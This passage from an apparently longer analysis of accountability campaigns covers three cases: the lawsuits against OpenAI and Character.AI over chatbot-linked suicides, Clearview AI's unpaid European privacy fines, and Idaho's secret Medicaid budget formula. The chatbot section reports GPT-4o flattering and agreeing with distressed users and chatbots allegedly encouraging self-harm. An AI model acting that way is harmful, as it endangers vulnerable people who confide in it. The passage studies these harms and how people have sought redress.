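They argued that the eight cases had nearly everything in common. All involved GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and harm that occurred in or after April 2025. The plaintiffs blamed the same design features, including a memory that stored personal details, human-like expressions of empathy and a tendency to agree with the user. Five cases concerned deaths. The people harmed were aged 16 to 48, and only two, Adam Raine and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey, were minors.

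The age range helped the lawyers' argument. People can easily attribute a single death to something in that child's life, such as illness or trouble at school. When people of different ages and circumstances report similar conversations, the product is an obvious candidate for what they had in common. The public face of the campaign has been a child, but the legal pattern also depends on adults.

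OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it on 3 February 2026, when there were twelve cases. The order paused the Raines' suit, the oldest of the twelve, and barred new motions about the exchange of evidence until the courts appointed a coordinating judge. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) treated the order as the point at which isolated complaints became large-scale product litigation. Focal News reported that the group had grown to 33 cases by 1 December.

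The same few firms found many of the plaintiffs and wrote their complaints, so some of the similarity between the cases may come from how the lawyers chose and described them. The number of suits, 33, also cannot show whether ChatGPT users are at greater risk than other people. About 720,000 people die by suicide worldwide each year, roughly 9 in every 100,000. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If they died by suicide at the world's average rate, there would be about 72,000 such deaths among them in a year even if the chatbot had no influence. This is only a rough estimate, because users differ from the world's population in age and much else.

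### What the families knew and what the companies knew

Families who could open a child's account knew what the child and the chatbot had written and when, though Garcia's testimony shows that even this information could be incomplete. The families did not know how the companies had tested their products, why they had chosen particular designs, or how many other users were in distress.

Some of that has since come out, mostly from OpenAI. On the day the Raines sued, the company wrote that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI said an updated model behaved as the company wanted in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm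 and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose the test conversations and wrote the criteria, and the figures do not cover GPT-4o in the months when the plaintiffs used it.

OpenAI had already admitted in May 2025 that it released an update to GPT-4o even though some of its testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and that it had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. It withdrew the update within days. Adam Raine died two weeks before the update was released, so it cannot explain his death, but the admission supports the families' broader claim that OpenAI was not testing for this kind of harm.

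OpenAI also publishes the rules it wants its models to follow. The Raines' lawyers compared successive versions and argued in October 2025 that the company had weakened them. Under the 2022 rules, the chatbot was supposed to refuse to discuss self-harm. From May 2024, it was supposed to stay in the conversation, let the user feel heard and encourage them to seek help. The change is defensible because a flat refusal can leave a distressed person alone. Only OpenAI's internal records can show whether it checked how the new rule worked over months of conversation with a teenager.

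Leaks have added less evidence than families' testimony and chat records. In 2024, employees told the Washington Post that OpenAI had compressed GPT-4o's safety testing into about a week. Those tests concerned catastrophic dangers such as help with weapons, so the report is weak evidence about emotional harm.

In October 2026, a newly unredacted version of Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI made public several conversations from 2025, some of them allegedly with children, in which chatbots encouraged users to starve or hurt themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the behaviour and noted that the company had since added safety measures. Testing a chatbot today reveals little about how it behaved a year ago, so investigators need the old conversations.

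### Did the chatbot cause the harm?

In the families' short causal story, a child confided in a product, the product responded badly, and the child died. As with Grok, the developer is usually also the deployer. The difficult step is showing that the product's response caused the death.

Chat records can establish the order of events because they contain the child's disclosures and the chatbot's replies, including any advice to seek help. The Raines said in their complaint that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said in its November 2025 answer that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both counts may be right, and together they suggest that the system could often detect the danger. The dispute is over whether offering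 help while continuing the conversation was enough.

No record can show what would have happened without the chatbot. OpenAI said that Adam had told ChatGPT he had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that his full chat history showed ChatGPT did not cause his death. That history makes it harder to say that the chatbot created the risk, but the chatbot may still have changed it, and a product open to everyone will inevitably have users who are already unwell. Mathias Habib's lawyers seem to have anticipated the same argument. They describe him as a healthy boy with no history of mental illness and say that the police found no family or emotional cause. That makes his case stronger, although a teenager may hide distress from everyone who could record it.

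Plaintiffs don't have to prove causation with certainty. Under California's usual test, they must show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, though not necessarily the only one. But courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one party responsible for another person's suicide, with exceptions that vary by state. A jury may therefore have to decide both what the chatbot contributed and how far its maker should have foreseen the result.

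OpenAI also argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT by breaking its terms, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission and forbid anyone to bypass its safety measures. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way it was designed to work. xAI similarly tried to blame the people who typed the requests to Grok, but the defence is weaker here because the user was also the person harmed. Shifting blame in this way is common. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) found that organisations often tried to limit their accountability in the 43 disputes it studied.

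### How the courts have treated the defences

The main ruling so far came in Garcia's case. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all of her claims, and that its app was not a product under product liability law. Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. On 20 May 2025 the federal judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead against Character.AI, its founders and Google. She dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, and removed Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the case.

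Conway accepted that Character.AI could assert its users' right to receive information, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She left the question for a later stage, which the case never reached. Tech Justice Law stressed that the founders had to stay in the case because of their personal involvement, but Conway had allowed them to challenge the court's authority over them again once both sides had exchanged evidence.

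The judge's decision on whether the app is a product affects which evidence matters. She treated it as a product only to the extent that the claims arose from alleged defects in the app, such as missing age checks and reporting tools, and not from the ideas or expressions in it. The chat records are the families' strongest evidence in public, but a court may class much of their content as ideas or expressions. Evidence about how the company designed and tested the app fits a defect claim best, and the company holds most of it.

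OpenAI is making a related argument in San Francisco, that ChatGPT is a service and that the strict standards of product liability therefore do not apply to it. The families reply that features favouring emotional intimacy over safety are design choices, and therefore defects.

### New laws and changes for minors

New York passed an early law on companion chatbots, which took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's governor signed a broader law, SB 243, on 13 October 2025, after Garcia campaigned for it. It requires operators to publish their procedures for preventing harmful conversations about suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps against sexual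 content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

SB 243 also requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. Companies could previously keep this figure private. A high number could mean either many users in distress or a very cautious system. An early version of the bill also required regular third-party audits, but the legislature dropped them. On the day he signed SB 243, the governor vetoed a stricter bill, supported by Common Sense Media, that would have barred children from many companion chatbots.

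OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and later began estimating users' ages from their behaviour. The controls help only if a parent sees a reason to turn them on, and Habib said his family had never worried about ChatGPT.

Character.AI added a separate model for teenagers after the first suits, and in October 2025 it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chat. At that point, no court had decided any of the suits against it, and none had been settled.

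| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 May 2025 | Judge Conway lets most of Garcia's claims proceed |
| 26 August | The Raines sue OpenAI |
| 11 September | The Federal Trade Commission orders seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, to explain how they protect minors |
| 15 September | Parents in Colorado sue Character.AI |
| 16 September | Parents testify to the Senate subcommittee |
| 13 October | California's governor signs SB 243 |
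| 28 October | Senators introduce a bill to ban AI companions for minors |
| 29 October | Character.AI announces its restriction |
| 25 November | The restriction takes full effect |
| 7 January 2026 | The parties in Garcia's case report a settlement in principle |

The dates make it difficult to separate the causes of Character.AI's decision to end these chats. The company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators, but a company facing several lawsuits is unlikely to say that it acted because of them. Garcia's suit had been running for a year and had produced only smaller changes, so litigation alone does not seem to have been enough, although the May ruling and the September suits increased the legal risk of continuing the chats. No law then in force required the company to end them. SB 243 would have allowed them to continue with safeguards, but the Senate bill introduced the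 day before the announcement would have banned them.

Character.AI also had fairly few users to lose from the change. It said fewer than 10% of its users gave their age as under 18, and its chief executive said earlier restrictions had driven many teenagers away. The true share of minors is uncertain because some children lie about their age.

OpenAI faced the same Senate hearing, an order from the same regulator and a lawsuit that received at least as much attention, yet it kept ChatGPT open to teenagers. Excluding them would have hurt its business far more, because many use ChatGPT for school, and the Senate bill was aimed mainly at companion chatbots. Most likely, publicity, lawsuits and regulators together made both companies act, and how far each one went depended on how much acting would hurt its business.

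### The litigation in December 2026

The suits against Character.AI ended without a trial. Garcia dismissed hers on 15 October 2026 as part of a wider settlement with many claimants, and she cannot bring it again. The Texas suit ended six days later. The court file does not contain the settlement terms. These outcomes resolved the families' claims but removed the public's best chance of seeing the company's internal documents. They also left open whether a chatbot's output is speech.

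Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October and was seeking a buyer. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It had also struggled to earn money, so the lawsuits may have been only one cause.

The 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI continue before Judge Ethan Schulman. The lawyers estimated in 2025 that the first eight alone would require testimony from at least 20 company employees and terabytes of documents. If the cases do not settle first, this evidence could reveal tests and decisions that the families have never been able to see.

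Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, many of them to parents, and that they cite its age ratings of 12+ and 13+ for the app. This is accountability politics. It avoids the hardest step in the families' causal story, because a state that accuses a company of deceiving consumers does not generally have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular child's death. But to show that OpenAI knew its assurances were false, the states will need evidence of what its staff knew. So far they have relied partly on whistleblowers and on the company's own publications.

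## Clearview AI's face database: complaints in many countries and unpaid fines

Campaigners against Clearview AI, a facial recognition company in New York, had most of the facts they needed by 2021, whereas the families suing OpenAI still need that company's internal records. Regulators in several countries agreed with the campaigners that Clearview had broken the law, and four EU countries fined it a total of €95.7 million. Nobody has reported that Clearview has paid any of it.

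### How the search engine works

Clearview, founded in 2017, runs a program that searches public web pages, including social media and news sites, and copies pictures in which it detects a human face. Software turns each face into a vector, a list of numbers describing features such as the distance between the eyes and the shape of the jaw. When a customer uploads a photo of an unknown person, the system finds the closest vectors in its database and returns the matching pictures with links to their source pages, which often name the person. A police officer with a still from a shop's security camera can find a suspect's social media profile in seconds, and could do the same with a photo of a protester.

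Clearview did not ask the people in the pictures for consent, and has argued in its defence that the pictures were already public. That defence is weak under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A photo is not biometric data in itself, as Vlačihová explains in *60 miliard tváří*, but the vector is. The GDPR forbids companies to process biometric data to identify people, with few exceptions. The privacy groups that complained about Clearview argued that people who post a photo have not made their biometric data public.

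### How the public found out

Few people had heard of Clearview before January 2020, when the New York Times reported that hundreds of police agencies were using it. The next month someone obtained the company's client list, and BuzzFeed News reported from leaked documents that people at more than 2,200 police forces, companies and other institutions had opened accounts. Clearview advertised its product mainly as a tool for law enforcement, but the users included staff at Walmart and Bank of America.

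The leak also contradicted some police forces. The New York Police Department said it had no formal relationship with Clearview, but the leaked data showed that its officers had run more than 11,000 searches. Both could be true, because Clearview gave free trial accounts to individual officers, sometimes without their chiefs' knowledge. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police, has less of an excuse. It first told the federal privacy commissioner that it was not using Clearview, then admitted in February 2020 that it was. It said it had used the system mainly to identify victims of online child abuse. The commissioner reported in 2021 that only about 6% of the RCMP's searches seemed to have that purpose, and that the force could not account for about 85%.

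Individuals supplied a different kind of evidence by using the GDPR, which lets anyone ask an organisation what data it holds about them. An Austrian learned from such a request that Clearview had his pictures and complained to the national regulator, according to *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023), published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. The Greek case began with a request that Marina Zacharopoulou sent in March 2021, according to Biometric Update's *Greek regulator fines Clearview €20M and orders biometric data deleted*.

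Journalists had shown that the database existed, and the leak showed who was searching it. An access request could confirm that a particular European was in it, which gave a regulator a complainant in its own territory. This is a rare case in which ordinary people could legally demand information from an AI developer, but the right still depends on the company answering. The Dutch regulator found that Clearview had ignored two requests, which is itself a violation. A reporter who sent one for Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025) also got no reply.

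### A boomerang aimed at a company

On 27 May 2021, four groups filed similar complaints in five countries. Privacy International, a London charity, complained in Britain and France, the Hermes Centre in Italy, Homo Digitalis in Greece, and noyb, a group led by the lawyer Max Schrems, in Austria. They based the complaints on access requests and on Privacy International's technical and legal analysis. According to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*, individuals and regulators had already acted separately, and the groups now wanted a coordinated response to a cross-border problem.

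In Keck and Sikkink's boomerang pattern, activists seek allies abroad because their own government ignores them. The European groups' own regulators listened to them but had very little power over an American company, so the groups needed an ally with more. The family of Mathias Habib, the Lebanese teenager, took a more promising route by finding lawyers who could sue OpenAI in California.

The campaign also had little symbolic material. Most people in the database don't know they are in it and have suffered nothing they could describe to a reporter. Randal Reid, a Black man from Georgia, was one of the few who could. He spent nearly a week in jail in 2022 after Louisiana police relied on a false Clearview match. Even in his case, the harm came through a detective who trusted the match, much as the harm from free baby formula came through hospitals.

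### The decisions and the fines

The regulators largely accepted the complaints. The Dutch authority was not among the five the groups had approached. It opened its own investigation and also received complaints from individuals, according to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*.

| Authority | Date | Decision | Fine | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg (Germany) | 2021 | Clearview wrongly refused to erase data | None | |
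| France | 16 December 2021 | Stop, and delete the data within two months | None | |
| Italy | 10 February 2022 | Processing illegal; delete the data | €20 million | None reported |
| United Kingdom | 23 May 2022 | Stop, and delete UK residents' data | £7,552,800 | Under appeal |
| Greece | 13 July 2022 | Stop, and delete the data | €20 million | None reported |
| France | 20 October 2022 | Clearview had not obeyed the 2021 order | €20 million | None reported |
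| France | 10 May 2023 | It still had not obeyed | €5.2 million | None reported |
| Austria | 10 May 2023 | Erase the complainant's data; appoint an EU representative | None | |
| Netherlands | 16 May 2024 | Four orders to end continuing violations | €30.5 million | None reported |

The Dutch authority announced its fine on 3 September 2024 and threatened up to €5.1 million more if Clearview did not comply, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands' DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*.

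The evidence that Clearview has not paid its European fines is good up to late 2025 and thinner after that. The French regulator confirmed in 2023 that it had received nothing, as TechCrunch reported in *France privacy watchdog fines Clearview again*. In April 2025, the Greek newsroom Solomon and its Italian partner IrpiMedia found that Clearview had not paid any European authority. That October, noyb said the company had not paid its EU fines, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). No payment has been reported since, and Pi and colleagues still described the company as non-compliant in 2026.

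### Why regulators could not collect

The GDPR applies to some companies outside the EU, but regulators need assets they can seize to collect a fine, and Clearview appears to have no offices or assets in the EU. The Greek tax authority would normally collect the Greek fine, but a spokesperson for the data protection authority told Solomon that collection could not even start because the company has no economic activity in Europe.

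Collecting the money in the United States is no easier. A 2021 study for the EDPB warned that many countries, including the United States, do not treat foreign administrative penalties as binding, and no treaty obliges American courts to enforce these fines. Officials have also had trouble formally notifying the company. The Greek consulate in New York, where Clearview lists its legal address, tried to serve the decision and recorded in September 2024 that no representative had come to receive it. The Italian regulator was still working with the US Federal Trade Commission to notify Clearview three years after fining it, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* (2025).

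Because Clearview has no European office, its cases were also split among national authorities. Each authority can fine the company, but only on behalf of people in its own country, according to heise online's *Clearview*. Five years of work has therefore produced a series of national decisions that no single authority is responsible for enforcing.

Unpaid fines are common in European data protection, so Clearview's failure to pay proves little on its own. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that Ireland's regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and collected barely €20 million. But Irish fines become payable only once a court confirms them, and the companies that owe them include Google and Meta, which have offices and large revenues in Europe. They can delay payment for years but are unlikely to escape it. Clearview, by contrast, has ignored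 the EU decisions without challenging them in court.

Clearview says it owes nothing. Its chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, said in response to the Dutch fine that the company had no place of business or customers in the EU and did nothing else that would bring it under the GDPR. Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, argued that it could not delete French residents' data because nobody can tell from a public photo whether someone is a French citizen.

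Regulators that can't reach Clearview can still act against organisations in their own countries that use its system. Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using it. The Dutch authority later warned Dutch organisations that using Clearview is illegal and could bring heavy penalties, and began looking into whether the company's directors are personally liable. Deterring users may be the main practical effect of the European decisions, since Clearview now has little prospect of selling to European police forces, though the company says it isn't selling to them anyway.

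### The British and Canadian courts

Clearview did contest its fine in Britain. The Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, first proposed just over £17 million but issued a smaller fine. A tribunal quashed it in October 2023, ruling that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025. Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. No judgment had been reported by early December.

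British law covers a foreign company if its use of personal data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out three disputed points, relying on the written argument of Privacy International, which is intervening on the Commissioner's side:

- whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour by building and searching its database
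- whether, if it does not, its work is closely enough related to the monitoring its customers do
- whether the law exempts that work because the customers are foreign governments

Privacy International says that Clearview loses if the court finds that the company itself monitors people, because it claims no exemption for its own activities. The higher tribunal had interpreted monitoring broadly, holding that a company can do it automatically. The charity also argues that only governments, not private contractors, can claim the protection owed to governments.

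Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial commissioners began a joint investigation in 2020, and Clearview stopped operating in the country that July. In February 2021 the commissioners reported that Clearview had broken Canadian privacy laws, and recommended that it stop collecting Canadians' images and delete the ones it had. Clearview went to court, arguing that Alberta's law no longer applied to an American company that had left Canada. Courts in Quebec and British Columbia ruled against Clearview on similar questions in 2026, and Alberta's Court of Appeal ruled against it on 4 December, according to Mach (2026), in *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law*.

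The Alberta court held that the province's law applied to Clearview because the company had sold its service there before it left and had built its business so that it could not avoid collecting Albertans' pictures. Ton-That had used much the same point about collection to explain why Clearview could not comply with the French order.

### The criminal complaint in Austria

On 28 October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers with Austrian prosecutors. The GDPR lets member states add criminal penalties, and Austria has done so for some violations. A criminal case would let the authorities act against the managers personally and use cross-border procedures that data protection regulators lack. Schrems said such procedures are used even for stolen bikes. noyb says that executives could face jail, particularly if they travel to Europe.

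The complaint is a clever response to a company with no European assets, because the company's executives may still want to visit Europe. But it can work only if prosecutors take it up.

### What Illinois could do

Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to tell people in writing and get their written permission before collecting a scan of their face or a fingerprint, and bans companies from selling the scans. People can sue without waiting for a regulator, and can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that they need not show any further harm. American states must honour one another's court judgments, so a company in New York cannot ignore a judgment from Illinois the way it can ignore a fine from Greece.

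Illinois has about 12.7 million residents. If a tenth of them had a valid claim at the lowest rate, Clearview would owe about $1.27 billion. Its investors valued the company at $225 million in January 2024.

Clearview started making concessions within months of the first lawsuits. In May 2020 it told a federal court that it was closing the accounts of private companies and of all customers in Illinois. It also said it would stop creating vectors from photos whose embedded data placed them in the state. These steps show that Clearview could make some effort to leave a population out when it had a reason to, though they don't quite refute Ton-That, since a photo's location doesn't prove where the person in it lives.

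The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several local groups, including organisations that work with survivors of sexual violence, sued the same month. They settled in May 2022. Clearview agreed to:

- stop giving most private companies and individuals anywhere in the United States access to its database, permanently
- stop serving Illinois state and local agencies, including the police, for five years
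- let Illinois residents ask it to block their faces from search results
- stop giving trial accounts to individual police officers without their employers' approval

The last term addressed the practice that had let officers use Clearview without their chiefs knowing. The settlement did not stop Clearview from collecting faces or selling searches to police elsewhere. The five-year ban expires in May 2027.

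Separate class actions, which federal judges had combined into one case, ended in a settlement that a judge approved in March 2025. It gave the class a 23% stake in Clearview, worth about $52 million at the 2024 valuation. The lawyers accepted a share of the company because it could not have paid a large judgment in cash. The class would receive money if Clearview went public or was sold, or could choose a share of its revenue instead. The settlement therefore gives the people whose faces Clearview copied a financial interest in its success. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, partly because the deal did not require the company to change its practices.

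### Exposed in one place, sensitive everywhere

Keck and Sikkink expect pressure to work only on a target that is both exposed and sensitive to it. Clearview has been indifferent to its European fines, and it seems insensitive to damage to its reputation in Europe. Greek officials chose the maximum fine for its symbolic weight, and one of them told Solomon, "It's the strategy of name and shame." Shaming the company in Athens probably does little to its sales in the United States, where its customers are mostly police and immigration agencies. Techdirt blogger Tim Cushing noted in July 2026 that US immigration enforcement was still spending money on Clearview.

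Clearview is very sensitive to material pressure. In the British case, it argued that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). But it is not exposed to that pressure in the EU. Indonesia could threaten X by blocking Grok because X wanted Indonesian users, whereas European governments have no Clearview market to close. Sensitivity and exposure therefore need separate tests. The Illinois cases are the best evidence for this, because the same company with the same product made concessions once a court could reach its money.

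Exposure also had a limit that Keck and Sikkink's examples do not show. The class action plaintiffs' claims were so large, and Clearview so small, that pursuing them in full would probably have bankrupted the company and left the plaintiffs with nothing. They settled for shares in the company. The ACLU, which sought changes in Clearview's conduct rather than damages, won more such changes than the class action did.

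Neither route stopped Clearview from collecting images. The company claimed to have more than 3 billion when the European groups complained in May 2021. The Austrian regulator put the number at over 30 billion two years later, and by May 2025 it was over 60 billion.

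## Idaho's Medicaid budget formula: evidence released by court order

In 2011 Idaho's Department of Health and Welfare cut the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities, using a formula it refused to disclose. Campaigners therefore did not know how it had made the decisions they objected to. But a court could easily reach the department, whereas European regulators knew what Clearview had done and could not collect their fines. The ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group, sued the department in 2012 in K.W. v. Armstrong. The court ordered the department to release the formula, and in 2016 a federal judge ruled that it was too unreliable to be constitutional. At the start of 2026 the department had still not replaced the formula.

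### How the formula set a budget

Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, pays for the plaintiffs' care. They qualified for places in institutions but chose to live at home or in the community, which can cost the state less. Each year an assessor visited them, usually spoke to a relative or guardian as well, and filled in a form of about six pages. For example, the assessor rated how much help they needed to use the toilet on a four-level scale, from independent to total support.

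Software calculated a budget from the answers by starting with a fixed sum, called the constant, and adding or subtracting an amount for each answer. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives the figures for one woman, whose constant for 2011–12 was $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, making $30,167.94 before the remaining adjustments. The final figure limited what Medicaid would spend on her services that year.

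Idaho's formula is a statistical one, not a modern AI model. The department calculated the amounts from past records, and anyone with the spreadsheet and a completed form could redo the calculation by hand. The dispute is still relevant to AI because it was mainly about secrecy. A computer's output determined how much care people could have, and they saw the result but not the reasons for it. According to the ACLU of Idaho, the US Senate featured the case in a 2023 hearing on government use of AI.

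Disclosure would achieve less with a modern model, though, because nobody can read the reasons for a decision from billions of numerical weights. A court would have to order the release of more useful evidence, such as test results or the personal data the system used.

### Challenging the secrecy first

The department called its formula a trade secret, although it is a government body with no competitors. In the original complaint, which the ACLU of Idaho (2019) later posted online, the lawyers alleged that the department had cut budgets by as much as 42% without explanation.

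Proving a formula wrong normally requires seeing it, so the plaintiffs' lawyers first challenged the letters that announced the cuts. The US Constitution forbids states to take a person's property without due process of law, meaning a fair procedure, and courts have long applied this rule to public benefits. A state that cuts someone's benefits must give a reason detailed enough for the person to answer it. At this stage the plaintiffs didn't have to prove that any budget was too low, only that the letters failed to explain the cuts.

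According to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the department argued that calculating a lower budget did not deprive anyone of property or give them a right to a hearing. The federal appeals court disagreed, holding that people have a property interest in benefits they already receive.

The lawyers were practising what Keck and Sikkink call accountability politics, with the Constitution as the stated commitment. The department's failure to explain was itself the breach, so its secrecy helped the plaintiffs instead of leaving them without evidence. Pi and colleagues similarly advise campaigners to frame challenges as matters of procedural rights and not only as technical disputes.

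The judge blocked the cuts early in the case, and the two sides then agreed the terms of an injunction that restored the plaintiffs' earlier budgets. The department could not reduce them until it had sent explanations the court approved and released the documents behind its calculations. The US District Court for the District of Idaho required "unaltered and unredacted" copies of the spreadsheets, including earlier versions. In March 2014 the judge extended the injunction to everyone in the programme, about 3,600 people. That restored an estimated $16 million in assistance, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults* (2014). Having to pay the higher budgets until it complied gave the department a financial reason to explain its calculations.

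In Idaho, a court used its power first and the facts came out afterwards, the reverse of the order in the Argentine campaign. Birhane, Steed and colleagues observe in *AI auditing* (2024) that auditors with no formal connection to an organisation typically struggle to get the information they need. The Idaho lawyers, however, had the spreadsheets and could question the department's staff under oath.

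### What the records revealed

Much of the most damaging evidence came from the department's research analyst, Derrick Snow. The department had built the formula from records for 2009 and 2010, most of which were unusable.

| Reason for losing records | Lost | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Starting total | | 3,512 |
| Plainly wrong | about 1,300 | about 2,200 |
| Medicaid number matched nobody in the department's systems | 643 | about 1,570 |
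| Incomplete or unbelievable data, including a budget of $24 million | about 570 | 998 |
| Missing assessment data | 265 | 733 |

The judge said 66% of the records went unused, but that figure seems to leave out the first 1,300. The department used only 21% of the original 3,512 records.

The department replied that 733 records were still enough to be statistically significant, but the records had not gone missing at random. Snow found that the region around Caldwell was substantially underrepresented because of a change in its record-keeping. Even with a large enough sample, a formula can set wrong amounts for people the sample mostly leaves out. The judge added that so many known errors probably meant there were unknown ones too.

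Snow estimated that the formula set inadequate budgets for up to 10% of the 3,600 participants, or 360 people, and a programme manager thought about 15%, or 540 people, might need more. The department pointed out that the average participant spent less than their budget, but hundreds of people could still have had too little.

Before the department abolished its system of human reviews, reviewers had raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. People with bad budgets were presumably more likely to ask for a review, so this figure can't be applied to all budgets, but it was still a strong reason to check the formula. The department had never counted how many people received too little, and it had not recalculated the formula every year, though it knew it should. The programme manager testified that the department had meant to run regular tests but had stopped on legal advice because of the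 lawsuit, so the litigation that exposed the errors also discouraged further checks.

### Why the court found a breach

American courts decide how much procedure a person is owed by weighing the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision and the value of further safeguards, and the cost to the government. The plaintiffs' interest was large because the budgets paid for help with eating, dressing and washing. The risk of error was also high, so Judge B. Lynn Winmill looked closely at whether people could get mistakes corrected.

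Participants mostly could not contest their budgets effectively. Staff could raise a budget on appeal only if "health and safety" required it, but nobody had defined that phrase, and staff did not explain their refusals. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian. The department did not specifically pay anyone to help with an appeal, and one of its service coordinators testified that most of her clients could not read the notice.

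The assessors also scored people's abilities and behaviour in a commercial booklet. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at their answers but could not copy them or use the booklet at a hearing. Its publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, feared that releasing it would reduce sales and teach people which answers to give. The second worry is reasonable, but Winmill thought the department could limit the harm by releasing only the scoring pages, under a protective order. He wrote that proving an error in the booklet would be impossible without it.

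In March 2016 Winmill ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property. Its inaccuracy became part of the case only after the plaintiffs had won access to the evidence for it. Experts for the two sides disagreed about how to repair the formula, so Winmill left that question open and ordered the department to work out a plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers. He also ordered it to define "health and safety", find every participant a competent helper and let people use the booklet in appeals.

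The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (June 2016) confirmed a right to inspect and copy the budget-setting information. The partial settlement behind the judgment gives that right to the public as well as the plaintiffs. In the chatbot lawsuits, by contrast, a settlement can end the case before the public sees any internal documents.

### The replacement that never arrived

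The two sides then settled the class action, and Winmill approved the agreement in January 2017. The department promised a new budget system and aimed to finish it within 24 months. It missed that target and also the June 2022 deadline that Winmill set in December 2020.

The department blamed several obstacles, including conditions on the extra federal money Idaho had accepted during the pandemic. It said the federal Medicaid agency would let it introduce the new assessment only alongside the old one, so it chose to wait until the conditions expired in 2024. In the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), Winmill accepted that running two systems was undesirable but objected that the department had decided to wait on its own, without looking for more money or asking him for more time.

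A bigger obstacle was the new assessment, the Supports Intensity Scale, which belongs to the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities. An assessor discusses 49 items with the participant and rates how much help each one requires. The department planned to send participants every rating and the scoring key, far more than the first plaintiffs had received. But the lawyers also wanted participants to be able to see the manual when their budgets fell, because the manual told assessors what to consider when choosing a rating.

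The association refused. Its position was hard to defend because it sold the manual on its own website, although it had a policy on who was qualified to buy it. In April 2023 it gave notice that it would not renew its contract with the department's contractor. The department still asked the court to keep the manual from participants, hoping to save the contract. In August a magistrate judge denied the request, and the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023) describes the assessment without its manual as "a black box for participants". The ruling stood in 2024, and the association stopped working with Idaho.

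Winmill found the department in contempt of court in March 2025. He said it was a close call, because the department had made serious efforts, and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for one year of monitoring. He refused to impose the interim budget rules the plaintiffs had asked for, saying that "federal courts aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements".

By September 2025 the state had narrowed the choice to three new assessments and expected to announce one by the end of the year, according to the Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities' *Community NOW!* (2025). In January 2026 it was still looking for a model and said it was "back to square one" in the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026).

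### What the plaintiffs won

The ACLU of Idaho's page on *K.W. v. Armstrong* lists the case as won but notes that the state has yet to introduce a fair system. The victory has still helped participants, who keep the highest budget they have received since July 2011 while the state works on the replacement, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. People who appeal can also get a trained helper paid for by Medicaid.

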